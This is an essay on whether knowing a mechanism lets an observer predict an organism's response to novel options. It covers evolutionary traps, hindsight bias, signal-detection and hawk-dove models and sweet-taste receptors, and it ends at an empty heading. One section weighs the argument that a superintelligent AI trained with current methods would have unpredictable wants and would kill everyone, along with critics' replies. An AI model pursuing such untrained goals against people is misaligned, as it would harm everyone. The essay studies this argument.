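# Predicting responses to novel options from knowledge of the underlying mechanism

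## Mismatches, mechanisms and what counts as foreseeing a response

Animals and people often respond strongly to things that did not exist while their species evolved. People enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy, and turtle hatchlings crawl towards street lamps. Biologists, psychologists and physicians study such cases as evolutionary mismatch. They can often explain afterwards how something new triggered a sense organ or habit that worked well in the old surroundings. It is harder to say whether anyone who knew how the sense organ or habit worked could have predicted the response. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar question, since they can examine a network's internal computation and want to use it to predict how the network will respond to new inputs.

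### Mismatch, trap, cue and novel option

Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, tells of a Cuban tree frog in southern Florida that climbed a tree in a backyard and swallowed a Christmas light. For thousands of years the only glows that such frogs saw on trees came from luminescent insects, and a frog that attacked a glow got a meal. The glow is the cue, a detectable feature that triggers or steers a response. The bulb is a novel option, something the frog's ancestors never met. The attack on the bulb is an evolutionary mismatch: a response that served the ancestors and serves the animal badly in a changed environment. (This frog got off lightly. It eventually spat the bulb out.)

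Not every definition of mismatch requires harm. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a change in the environment that stops or impairs a trait in producing the effect for which selection favoured it, and he leaves open whether the organism suffers. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats. Where there are no cats, those mechanisms go unused and the mice are better off. The harmful sense fits lamps and sweeteners well enough, but for prediction it matters that foreseeing a response is different from foreseeing its harm. A frog's response to a glow depends on the frog, but to predict the damage we also need to know what is glowing.

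An evolutionary trap is a mismatch in which the organism prefers a harmful option although a better one is available. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, coined the term in a looser sense, for cases in which a formerly reliable cue no longer predicts the same outcome. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, ask for evidence that animals prefer the option to others within reach and that those which choose it survive or reproduce less well. Male jewel beetles in Australia mobbed brown beer bottles and ignored fertile females nearby, which is a severe trap. Robertson and Blumstein also recognise an "equal-preference" trap, in which animals show no preference between a good option and a bad one. The case of one frog and one bulb does not establish either kind of trap, because nobody offered the frog a firefly at the same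 time.

Novelty is also hard to define. Cofnas reports the complaint that the same thing can be described as familiar or novel, depending on which features one picks out. A Christmas light is new as an object made of glass and wire but familiar as a small glow on a branch. To predict the frog's response, one has to describe the light by the features the frog's eyes and brain respond to, and which features those are is a fact about the mechanism.

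### Three things an observer may know

Suppose a biologist wanted to predict how tree frogs would respond to Christmas lights before anyone had hung them in Florida gardens. She might have known the frogs' selection history, meaning which behaviours had helped their ancestors reproduce. Eating glowing things on trees had helped, because those things were food. She might have known the frogs' past behaviour, for example from field notes on frogs that snapped at fireflies. Or she might have known the mechanism, meaning the parts and processes that turn an input into a response.

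She would expect from the history that frogs attack luminous insects, but she would have to guess which features of the insects matter. She could reason from past behaviour by resemblance. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* calls this reasoning by its usual name, the "cue similarity hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a novel cue tends to evoke the usual response if it resembles a cue that mattered in the past. That response can help the animal (fleeing an unfamiliar predator that looks like a familiar one) or kill it (swallowing plastic that looks like prey). *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) cites supporting evidence from Australian bush rats, which defend themselves more strongly against novel predators that are more closely related to the predators they know.

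Things resemble each other in many respects. Robertson and Blumstein warn that people are commonly unaware of the cues that animals use, some of which neither human senses nor field equipment can detect. Knowing the mechanism would let an observer measure similarity, but it is possible to know that a trap exists without knowing the mechanism. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth*, a study of egg-laying in a non-biting midge, lists four questions about a suspected trap: how fitness varies between habitats, whether the animals prefer some habitats, which cues they use, and what mechanisms underlie the choice. A field biologist can answer the first two without knowing the answers to the others.

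A mechanism also has levels, and an observer may know one but not the next. At the level of the receptor, she would know which wavelengths the light-sensitive cells in the frog's eye absorb and the dimmest light that excites them. At the level of the circuit, she would know how nerve cells combine those signals, and therefore what size, brightness and movement of a spot set off a strike. At the level of the whole behaviour, she would have a rule such as "strike at small lights when hungry". *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes human psychology at this last level, as a collection of if–then mechanisms that take cues as input: if food tastes sweet, then eat it immediately. Such a rule yields predictions quickly, but it has no numbers in it. It doesn't specify how sweet the food must be, or what happens when it is also bitter.

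Receptor data are quantitative but do not show how an animal will act, and Cofnas's analysis helps to explain why. He distinguishes an inner state that tracks some condition in the world from the machinery that uses that state to produce a response. A changed environment can cause either to fail. An animal may register the wrong thing, or it may register the right thing and respond in a way that no longer works. Knowledge of a receptor is informative only about what the animal registers.

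In an artificial neural network, the internal computation that turns an input into an output corresponds to an animal's mechanism. Training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in that computation according to how well the outputs score, corresponds to selection. Interpretability researchers try to explain the network's behaviour from the computation, while others rely on its training or its past answers.

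### Forecast and retrodiction

A forecast is a prediction stated before anyone knows the response to the novel option. A retrodiction is an explanation, given afterwards, that shows that the response followed from the mechanism. Zimmer's account of the frog also explains the response afterwards, but it starts from selection history.

Hindsight bias makes retrodictions look easier than they were. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as people's tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. They report that outcomes with a straightforward causal explanation produce more of the bias than ambiguous ones do. Surprising outcomes can also produce it, but only after people have found a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. An account of a mechanism is such an explanation, so one would expect the bias to be strong in the study of mismatches, where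 an event seems odd until someone describes the receptor involved.

*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises two relevant experiments. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff had people read the designs of experiments. Those who also saw the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to replicate, than those who considered the same results as hypothetical. In 1995, Wong gave participants descriptions of 12 studies of teaching methods, sometimes with the real result and sometimes with its opposite, and found that adding an explanation made the stated result seem more obvious.

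The evidence for the effect is less solid than its fame suggests. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 1977 work, which succeeded with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. For a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, on 112 online workers and 166 students, and found little sign that knowing an outcome or reading an explanation of it biased participants. They suspect they accidentally removed the bias by asking every participant to explain how the study could have come out differently.

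If they are right, their accident can also be used to check retrodictions, by asking whether the same mechanism would have explained the opposite response. If the frog had ignored the bulb, one could have explained that by pointing out that fireflies flash and move about, whereas a bulb glows steadily in one place. An explanation that would have worked for either response did not make the actual one foreseeable.

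The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out a long dispute over whether it matters when a prediction was made. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impress only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". For Keynes, what counts is the support a hypothesis has apart from the data it fits, and hypotheses proposed in advance usually have more of it. A later idea, use-novelty, is a compromise. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if everyone already knew the evidence. The standard example is an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about but which, on this account, Einstein did not use in constructing relativity.

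Some retrodictions of mismatches are therefore nearly as good as forecasts. Suppose physiologists worked out a frog's visual circuit in the laboratory without considering Christmas lights, and the circuit turns out to imply that the frog will strike at a steady glow. Their account of the circuit has then passed a fair test, which it would not have done if someone had settled the details after hearing about the bulb. Critics object that use-novelty makes evidence depend on what a theorist was thinking, which outsiders can rarely check. A dated forecast avoids this problem because anyone can look up the date.

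A forecast can still be too safe to be worth much. Karl Popper wanted predictions to be risky, meaning that without the theory one would have expected something else. The natural comparison for a forecast from mechanism is a forecast from resemblance alone. If anyone who had watched frogs eat fireflies would have predicted the strike at the bulb, a correct forecast doesn't show that knowledge of the retina helped.

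### How much a prediction commits to

The easiest kind of prediction gives only the direction of the response. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* sorts first responses to a new stimulus into approaching, avoiding and ignoring it. A random guess among the three would be right a third of the time, so a single correct prediction is weak evidence of understanding.

A further step is to predict the strength of the response, such as how fast the animal comes, from how far away, and how much it eats. The next is to predict how the animal ranks several options. Any claim about a trap needs this ranking, because a trap involves a preference. Strength does not automatically give the ranking. A frog might strike equally fast at a bulb and at a firefly when it meets each alone, but still reliably choose one when it sees both.

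Some traps allow only one response in a lifetime, because the error is fatal or because the animal makes the choice only once, as with spawning in some species. An observer then has only the first response to predict. To predict behaviour over weeks or years of repeated encounters, the observer also needs to know how the animal learns. Some animals never get the feedback they would need. A female frog that leaves the pond after laying her eggs, for example, never finds out that the pond dried up. Experience can even make the mistake worse. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes gannets that learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, a food unsuitable for their chicks.

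### Five conditions for a prediction from mechanism

Knowing a mechanism is not yet having a prediction. Five further things have to hold.

1. Someone thinks to ask about the option. Parents who have covered every electric socket in a flat may never have wondered what a toddler will do with a dishwasher tablet.

2. The observer can describe the option in the inputs that the mechanism takes. An automatic door opens for whatever its sensor registers, so a visitor's name and business are no help in predicting whether it will open. Animals that time their spring breeding by day length ignore a warm winter, and a forecaster who describes the winter in degrees will get the date wrong.

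3. The observer knows how the mechanism responds to those input values, even outside the natural range. Someone who has only ever weighed people on a bathroom scale cannot tell whether, under a piano, it will show the true weight, stick at its maximum or break.

4. This mechanism is the one that settles the choice. A shopper may like the taste of one coffee best and buy another because it is cheaper.

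5. No other mechanism and no later learning overrides it. A child who finds a candle flame irresistible reaches for it once.

The shopper never acted on her taste because she chose on price, whereas the child did act on the attraction, until pain and memory put an end to it. This distinction will sometimes be hard to draw in practice.

The condition that causes trouble depends on the kind of mismatch, and Yong and colleagues distinguish three kinds. First, a cue may be stronger or weaker than anything in the ancestral environment, as when beer bottles exaggerate the colour and gloss of a female beetle. Prediction is then limited by what the observer knows about responses outside the natural range. Second, a new source of a cue may replace the old one, as street lamps replace the moon for moths. The observer then has to work out what the lamp and the moon have in common for a moth. Third,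 the mechanism may work normally but produce a result that has become harmful, as when migrating birds fly into glass. The observer needs little physiology to predict that the birds will fly along their usual course, but has to think of asking about the glass.

Several of these conditions are already met in hindsight. Once a frog has swallowed a bulb, nobody needs to think of asking whether it would, light was evidently the relevant input, and the urge to strike evidently outweighed anything else that might have moved the frog. A forecaster has to work all of this out beforehand. Showing that nothing else will interfere requires a list of the animal's other mechanisms and some reason to believe the list is complete.

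## What selection history predicts without the mechanism

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known argument against predicting preferences from selection history in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Part of their case is that nobody can tell from an AI's training what the AI will want, which they support with an analogy to human evolution that uses ice cream as its example.

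### The ice cream argument

Liu (2025), in *I ate bear fat to prove a point*, retells the analogy. Imagine aliens who have studied human evolution closely. They know that the human body needs chemical energy in forms it can digest, so they expect people to crave fat and sugar. They may also expect a craving for salt, because the body has to keep its salinity steady. They therefore predict that people will like something fatty, sweet and salty. Bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does, but ice cream is what people make by the tonne. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

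1. Selection favoured ancestors who sought out fat, sugar and salt.
2. Observers who know this, and nothing about how taste works, will predict that people most want whatever food combines the three best.
3. Bear fat with honey and salt flakes combines them at least as well as ice cream.
4. People want ice cream more.
5. So selection history did not reveal what people would want once they could make foods their ancestors never had.
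6. Training shapes an AI much as selection shaped people.
7. So knowing how developers trained an AI does not reveal what it will want once it can make new options for itself.

The book states this conclusion strongly. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) quotes the book as calling the preferences of a mature AI "complicated, practically impossible to predict".

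Few people dispute that selection gave humans a taste for fat, sugar and salt, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an observer could infer somewhat more than that. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on their book and its critics, describes a dialogue in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want. One expects humans to care about reproduction itself, so that they eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects humans to have separate drives that used to go along with reproduction, such as a liking for tasty food, and to value these for their own sake. Contraception and calorie-free sweeteners show that the second alien is right. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, imagines creatures like those the first alien expected. They would stop eating fatty food once they learned that it no longer helped them reproduce, and they would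 never invent condoms or cookies.

The second alien is a character written by people who knew the answer, so its success hardly counts as a forecast. Still, the reasoning seems sound. An observer who knew only people's selection history could work out that some future food would appeal to them without doing them any good, though it is much less clear that the observer could predict which food.

The snack's composition fits the aliens' description better than ice cream's does. Ice cream is typically about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is about 82% sugar and rendered animal fat is nearly all fat, so equal parts of the two come to about 41% sugar and 50% fat before any salt. Yudkowsky used to say that human ancestors had nothing that combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. When a critic calculated the figures for honey poured over animal fat, Yudkowsky conceded the point and replied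 that the analogy was, if anything, more meaningful now, because the appeal of ice cream seemed to depend on properties such as being cold, which match nothing obvious in ancestral life. His earlier version was a retrodiction from selection history, and it had sounded right even though its central fact was wrong.

The aliens' weakest assumption is that people will want a food more the more fat, sugar and salt it contains. Selection history does not imply this. A stomach can handle only so much fat at one sitting, and people who try to make a meal of pure tallow feel sick. Even in ice cream, the best-liked mixture seems to have only about 15% sugar and 15% fat. Aliens who took the stomach's limits into account would have predicted that people prefer a moderate amount, but they would have needed to study digestion and taste to predict how much.

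### Six people rate the snack

In November 2025, at a residency for bloggers called Inkhaven, Liu began to test whether people really want ice cream more than bear fat. The recipe called for raw fat, but to avoid parasites Liu ordered a jar of rendered fat from a company in Vermont. Liu wrote the opening of the post before tasting anything, "still ignorant but optimistic", and then served the fat with local honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers.

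About ten people tried the snack, and six of them filled in a survey. They rated it between 7 and 10 out of 10, and ice cream between 6 and 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the snack and one gave both a 10. Both foods averaged exactly 8.5. Liu, who was not among the six, rated the snack 6 or 7 and thought it would do better as an appetiser than as a dessert.

Liu acknowledges several limitations. Everyone who answered had chosen to try bear fat and had stayed long enough to complete a form. They may have enjoyed the novelty. Nobody served ice cream alongside the snack, so they compared it with their memory of ice cream, and they may have been comparing fancy honey and salt with ordinary supermarket ice cream. Yudkowsky suspected that some of his readers just wanted to prove him wrong. He also asked why nobody was betting on the snack's commercial success if a third of those who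 try it like it better than ice cream.

Six replies from such a group cannot establish which food people in general prefer. But they are evidence against one reading of the argument, that bear fat with honey is funny because it is obviously revolting. If the aliens had predicted only that people would like the snack, they would have been mostly right.

### Liking a food and choosing it above all others

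Knowing what an agent likes is not enough for the book, which is about what the agent picks when it can have nearly anything. Someone can rate two foods equally high and still take one of them every evening. Testing choice would require stocking a freezer with both, free of charge, and checking a month later what was left. Shop sales are a poor substitute because they depend on much besides taste.

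Several of Liu's readers pressed that last point. They argued that bears are hard to farm and perhaps impossible to domesticate, whereas people had already domesticated cattle for milk and learned to extract sugar from plants. Aliens who knew anything about farming would therefore have quickly ruled out bear fat. One reader added that cream is fat dispersed in water, which makes it easier to digest in quantity than pure fat, and that people have good reason to be wary of wild meat because it may carry parasites. On this view, ice cream is roughly what one should expect from creatures that like fat and sugar, keep cows and want to avoid illness.

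Supply explains why supermarkets don't sell bear fat much better than it explains why they sell ice cream. Dairy cattle and plant sugar also make sweetened butter, sweet cheese, custard and milkshakes possible, and farming doesn't explain which of these foods people prefer or why they freeze the mixture. How much this matters depends on how exact the forecast has to be. An alien who predicted "something sweet made from milk" would deserve a good deal of credit, since gelato, frozen yoghurt and soft serve are popular too. It would probably have failed to name the best-selling product, partly because that depends on accidents of history such as who first had cheap refrigeration.

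People also produced these explanations already knowing the answer. Another reader challenged the sceptic to make an equivalent prediction about some feature of the evolved world that he did not already know. He replied that it was unclear what he should pretend not to know, since aliens who had crossed space to watch humans would surely have noticed what humans did with wolves. Both have a point. A forecast from selection history can be judged only when the information the forecaster may use is specified, and in the parable it never is. A comment on *Inner alignment in salt starved rats*, an essay about how rats come to seek salt, argues that the rat's machinery for hunger and thirst looks simpler to people than it should because they share much of it. Similarly, ice cream may look like an obvious invention mainly to those who already have a human sense of taste.

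If scarcity were the only thing keeping people from bear fat, the book would have a bigger problem than a quarrel about supermarkets suggests. Its argument is supposed to show that prediction fails when constraints are lifted, but richer and more powerful people would move towards the snack, just as the aliens predicted. Defenders answer that people with such freedom would go further and engineer foods that nobody has yet imagined, or alter their own taste buds. That may well be true, but tasting existing foods can't confirm it.

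### Whether training resembles selection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) he argues that evolution worked on human behaviour only indirectly, through the genome, whereas developers train the whole system. Evolution produced a brain with reward circuitry, and that brain learns during a single lifetime. When a child eats ice cream, the circuitry responds and the child becomes more likely to eat it again. On this view, a liking for ice cream is the ordinary result of being rewarded for eating it. Developers can also penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it, whereas evolution could not penalise a desire for a food that did not yet exist.

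Pope's account works better after the child has tried ice cream than before. Anyone can predict that a child who enjoyed it will want more, but predicting the enjoyment itself requires knowing what activates the reward circuitry, which is knowledge of the mechanism. Defenders of the analogy can also reply that if an AI keeps learning after its release, its developers will have chosen the rule that gives out rewards but not each occasion on which it does so. This would put them in much the same position as evolution.

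Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, add an argument about information in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that a genome contains very little information compared with a brain, and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, so selection can adjust behaviour only coarsely. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. Evolution is therefore more like training an algorithm that then trains a network, and the quirks of that network would unsurprisingly be hard to predict from the outer goal. They say upbringing is a better comparison for gradient descent. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it.

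The example is convincing for the kind of loans the elders talked about. It doesn't show what the same person will think of an instalment plan with no interest but a large late fee. The book's argument is about new options like this one, and more direct training doesn't by itself make them familiar. Such training may still narrow the range of likely answers, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares grant.

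Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory behind the book explains data after the fact and makes no clear predictions. This is only partly fair as a criticism of the ice cream argument, because anyone could refute a claim that observers cannot predict something by predicting it. Hanson objects instead that the argument would prove too much, since it applies to any descendants whom selection or training has changed, including future humans. He suspects that past selection allows at least some predictions.

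Falk Lieder proposed a general recipe for such predictions in a January 2026 discussion of Hanson's essay. He argued that any creature shaped by selection can be expected to have detectors for reaching subgoals that matter to its success, such as finding energy-rich food. Each detector responds to a limited number of features with limited precision, and is precise mainly about distinctions that mattered in the past. A stimulus is therefore likely to trigger the detector falsely if it resembles the real thing in those features and did not exist while the detector evolved. Lieder thought this recipe made ice cream, sucralose and contraception all predictable.

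Erich Grunewald replied that the recipe might work for such simple cases but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism. He suggested that it might show that failures are likely, but not which ones. That seems right, and even in the simple cases Lieder was explaining preferences everyone already knew about. To predict a new preference with his recipe, an observer would have to know which features a detector responds to and which mistakes used to be harmful.

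### Adding cues and payoffs

Biologists have a mathematical model that takes those two kinds of knowledge as input. It comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how an observer should decide from imperfect evidence whether something is present. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes using the model to predict an animal's first response to something unfamiliar.

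Suppose an animal meets an object and can approach it or stay away. Approaching a good object brings a benefit b, approaching a bad one does harm c, and staying away does neither. In the past, a share p of the objects were good. The animal cannot tell directly which kind it has met, but it perceives a cue that is more common in one kind than in the other. Let P(cue|good) be the chance that a good object shows the cue and P(cue|bad) the chance that a bad one does.

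Of all the objects the animal's ancestors met, the fraction that were good and showed the cue was p × P(cue|good). The fraction that were bad and showed it was (1 − p) × P(cue|bad). Approaching objects with that cue paid off on average if the total benefit exceeded the total cost:

p × P(cue|good) × b > (1 − p) × P(cue|bad) × c

Dividing both sides by p × b × P(cue|bad) gives the rule in its usual form. Approach if

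P(cue|good) / P(cue|bad) > (1 − p)c / (pb)

The left side is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 means the cue was twice as common among good objects as among bad ones. The right side is the threshold the ratio must exceed, which depends only on how common good objects were and how much the animals stood to gain or lose. The model assumes that selection tuned the animals to this threshold and that they still use it immediately after the environment changes.

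Suppose a good object is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −5. Two populations have the same senses but different pasts. In population A's past, 90% of the objects were good, and in population B's, only half were. Both now encounter a new object whose cue has a likelihood ratio of 2.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Past share of good objects (p) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | 0.1 × 5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5 × 5 / 0.5 = 5 |
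| Likelihood ratio of the new cue | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the object is good, going by the past | about 95% | about 67% |
| Average payoff of approaching, going by the past | about 0.68 | −1 |
| Predicted response | approach | stay away |

Population A approaches the new object and population B avoids it, so A is harmed if the object is harmful, and B misses a meal if it is harmless food. Neither has made an error of reasoning, since each response would have been the best one in that population's past. Population A would approach even an object with a ratio of 0.6, whose cue was somewhat more common among bad objects, because bad objects were so rare in its past.

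This goes well beyond what the aliens had. They knew that fat, sugar and salt had been worth finding, but they didn't know how often sweet or fatty things had turned out to be bad or how much harm those things did. Still, the rule predicts only whether an animal will approach a new object. If the animal would approach either of two new objects, the rule doesn't predict which it would choose if it met them together.

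A small error about the past can also reverse the forecast. With these payoffs and a ratio of 2, the response switches at p = 5/7, or about 0.71. An observer who believes that 65% of past objects were good predicts that the animals will stay away, but if the true figure was 75%, they will approach. Field biologists rarely know the composition of an ancestral environment to within ten percentage points, so the model is more dependable for populations whose pasts differed greatly.

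Island species that evolved without predators, where nearly everything that moved was harmless, often ignore signs of danger. If 99.9% of the animals they met were safe, the threshold at the same stakes falls to about 0.005, and they should flee only from a cue at least 200 times as common among dangerous animals as among safe ones. At the other extreme, *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* predicts that prey will flee correctly from an unfamiliar predator if they evolved among many kinds of predator, if failing to flee used to be very harmful and if needless flight did little harm. Naturalists knew about fearless island animals long before anyone wrote down this model, so its success in explaining them is retrodiction.

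The Australian bush rats defend themselves more strongly against relatives of familiar predators, which is evidence about the likelihood ratio but doesn't test the threshold. To test the threshold, an experimenter would need two populations with similar senses and measurably different pasts, and would record which should approach a new object before showing it to both. The experimenter would also need to check that the animals can perceive the object, since fathead minnows in cloudy water, for example, don't see new predators well enough to learn about them. When an animal cannot perceive a cue at all, the likelihood ratio is in effect 1 and the animal's past alone determines its response. Population A would then approach and population B would not, whatever the object looked like.

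### Approach, avoid or ignore

So far, "staying away" has meant either fleeing from an object or ignoring it. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2021) extends the signal-detection framework to three options: approach, avoid and ignore. It outlines which animals are more likely to fall for a trap or overlook a useful resource, and distinguishes severe traps from moderate ones.

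Extending the example slightly, with illustrative numbers, shows why the third option matters. Suppose fleeing always has a payoff of −0.5 because it takes time and energy. Ignoring a good object has a payoff of 0, and ignoring a bad one has a payoff of −1 because a predator may catch an inattentive animal. Approaching a bad object still has a payoff of −5. The animal then does best to approach if the chance that the object is good exceeds 80%, to flee if it is below 50%, and to ignore the object in between. Population A, at about 95%, still approaches. Population B, at about 67%, ignores the object. A third population, with a past share of 0.3, is at 46% and flees. The two-option rule would group the last two together, although a biologist in the field would see them behave very differently. If the object is a predator, ignoring it is a mistake, but a smaller one than approaching it.

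Responding wrongly to neutral objects can also harm an animal. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* counts it as an error when wild animals are stressed by passing tourists or go out of their way to avoid them. An animal that does this often enough loses feeding time and energy to something harmless.

### When past payoffs are not enough

*Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) shows that exact knowledge of past payoffs does not always predict an animal's response when the payoff depends on what other animals do. The paper uses the hawk-dove game, a standard model of contests over a resource of value V, in which hawks fight and doves do not. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, and two doves share it. When two hawks fight, the winner gains V and the loser loses C, so each gains (V − C)/2 on average.

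If h is the share of hawkish behaviour in the population, a hawk's expected payoff per contest is (1 − h)V + h(V − C)/2 and a dove's is (1 − h)V/2. These payoffs are equal when h = V/C, and selection holds the population at that point as long as V is smaller than C. With V = 1 and C = 2, half of all behaviour is hawkish and everyone gains 0.25 per contest on average.

At least three mechanisms would make animals fight half the time on average. Half the animals might be born hawks and the other half doves. Every animal might choose at random each time, with even odds. Or every animal might judge the value of what is at stake and adjust how often it fights. If V never varied, an observer who recorded only the overall share of fights and the payoffs could not tell the three apart. Trimmer and colleagues work out what happens when V falls to 0.5, and the same formulas give the results for a rise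 to 1.5.

| Mechanism | Hawkish share and average payoff if V falls to 0.5 | Hawkish share and average payoff if V rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Born hawks and born doves | 50%; hawks −0.125, doves 0.125 | 50%; hawks 0.625, doves 0.375 |
| Random choice | 50%; 0 | 50%; 0.5 |
| Adjustment to value | 25%; 0.1875 | 75%; 0.1875 |

The animals that adjust do best when the resource loses value and worst when it gains value. When the resource is worth more, each animal sensibly fights more often, but the losses from the extra fights exceed the added value. An observer with perfect records of past behaviour and payoffs could therefore mispredict both the behaviour and its consequences. Real animals are more complicated than hawks and doves, but the problem arises in one of the simplest games biologists use, and Trimmer and colleagues report that it also arises in two other games.

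A solitary animal's response to a novel object is hard to predict for a related reason. The animal's ancestors never met the object's cue, so nobody can count how often that cue went with good or bad things. The observer has to place the object on a scale the animal already uses and extrapolate from past experience along it.

A modest difference in how much ancestral fruit varied can reverse the forecast for a novel berry. Suppose a bird judges berries by size. In its ancestors' environment, edible berries averaged 15 millimetres across and poisonous ones 10, and both followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 millimetres. A gardener then plants a hybrid with harmless berries of 25 millimetres. Extending the two curves to that size gives a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 in favour of edible, so birds with the past of population A or population B should eat the hybrid's berries.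 If the poisonous berries had twice that standard deviation, the ratio would be about 0.06 and birds from neither population should eat them.

Even an observer who knew the ancestral fruit perfectly could predict the bird's response to the hybrid only by assuming that the bird extends the curves as a statistician would. Selection had little opportunity to make it do so, because only about one edible berry in 30,000 would have been as large as the hybrid. A bird that ate anything over 12 millimetres and a bird that ate only berries between 12 and 22 millimetres would have had almost the same diet for thousands of generations, but only the first would eat the hybrid. To know in advance which kind of bird is in the garden, someone has to study how its eyes and brain respond to size.

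## Sweet taste: what the receptor predicts and what it leaves out

Chemists discovered the best-known artificial sweeteners by accident, before anyone knew how the tongue detects sugar. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Sweet sensations* tells several of the stories. In 1879 Constantine Fahlberg, a student of Ira Remsen at Johns Hopkins University, noticed at dinner that his bread tasted unusually sweet. He went back to the laboratory, tasted every substance he had worked with that day and found saccharin. About sixty years later Michael Sveda tasted cyclamate on a cigarette he was smoking at work, and in the 1960s James Schlatter licked a finger that had aspartame on it. A London laboratory made sucralose in 1976 by putting chlorine atoms into table sugar. According to the usual story, a chemist who spoke little English misunderstood a request to test the compound and tasted it.

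Selection history would not have helped anyone predict these results. It explains why people like sugar, but saccharin has a quite different structure from sugar. Aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as table sugar, though neither of the two linked amino acids it consists of tastes sweet by itself. The accidental discoveries were less improbable than they sound, because nineteenth-century chemists often tasted small amounts of whatever they had made and reported the taste alongside the colour and melting point. They must have tasted a great many compounds, and people retell the stories of the sweet ones.

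Chemists later looked for what the sweet molecules had in common. According to one theory, the "triangle of sweetness", a sweet molecule has three features that lie between about 0.30 and 0.55 nanometres apart. Two are atoms that can form hydrogen bonds with a protein in the taste buds, and the third is a non-polar region. Chemists were in effect inferring the shape of an unknown receptor from the shapes of the molecules that fit it. The Royal Society of Chemistry says such theories let chemists reserve expensive toxicity tests for molecules that have some chance of being sweet, although a person still has to taste the molecule. The triangle can't be the whole explanation, because one form of the amino acid tryptophan tastes sweet while its mirror image, which contains the same three distances, tastes bitter.

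### How a molecule becomes a sweet signal

Biologists found the receptor itself at the beginning of this century. Nelson, Hoon and colleagues (2001), in *Mammalian Sweet Taste Receptors*, showed that two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, combine to form it. In outline, it works like this:

1. A sweet molecule reaches a taste cell that carries T1R2 and T1R3 side by side in its outer membrane. Each protein has a large two-lobed part outside the cell (the "Venus flytrap" domain), a short connecting piece, and a bundle of seven helices that crosses the membrane.
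2. The molecule attaches to the receptor. Sucralose and aspartame, for example, settle between the two lobes of T1R2's flytrap, which changes the receptor's shape.
3. The change passes to the helices, and they activate a G protein, a kind of molecular switch on the inner side of the membrane.
4. The G protein turns on an enzyme called PLCβ2, which causes the cell to release calcium from its internal stores.
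5. The calcium opens a channel called TRPM5. Charged particles flow in and the cell's voltage rises.
6. The cell passes the signal to a nerve fibre, which carries it to the brainstem. From there it travels through the thalamus to the cortex.

Zhang, Hoon and colleagues (2003), in *Coding of sweet, bitter, and umami tastes*, tested the fourth and fifth steps with mice that lacked either PLCβ2 or TRPM5. The mice could not taste sweet things, amino acids or bitter things, but they could still taste sour and salt. Bitter-sensing cells therefore use the same internal machinery as sweet-sensing cells. The two kinds of cell differ in their surface receptors, which in bitter-sensing cells come from a separate family of about 30 proteins called T2Rs, and in what the animal does when they become active.

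In *Human receptors for sweet and umami taste*, Li, Staszewski and colleagues (2002) put the human T1R2 and T1R3 genes into cultured kidney cells, along with a dye that brightens when calcium rises. The cells responded to all 17 sweet substances tested, including six sugars, two sweet-tasting plant proteins and seven synthetic sweeteners. They responded to the sweet form of tryptophan but not to the bitter one. Cells with only one of the two genes did not respond to sucrose. The rat receptor responded to the same substances, except those that taste sweet to people but do not appeal to rodents, such as aspartame and the plant protein monellin.

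People already knew what all these substances tasted like, so the match is a retrodiction. It is a good one because Li and colleagues could not adjust the human proteins to fit the list. The rat cells responded weakly at first, so the researchers did adjust that experiment, trying a panel of G proteins until the response to sucrose improved. But they chose the G protein by its effect on the sucrose response, so the results for the other sweeteners were still a fair test.

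Researchers can also use cells like these to test a new compound. If calcium rises when they add it to the dish, they can predict that people will find it sweet. They don't need to understand why the compound fits the receptor, and the test is much easier than predicting sweetness from the receptor's structure.

### Mice with borrowed receptors

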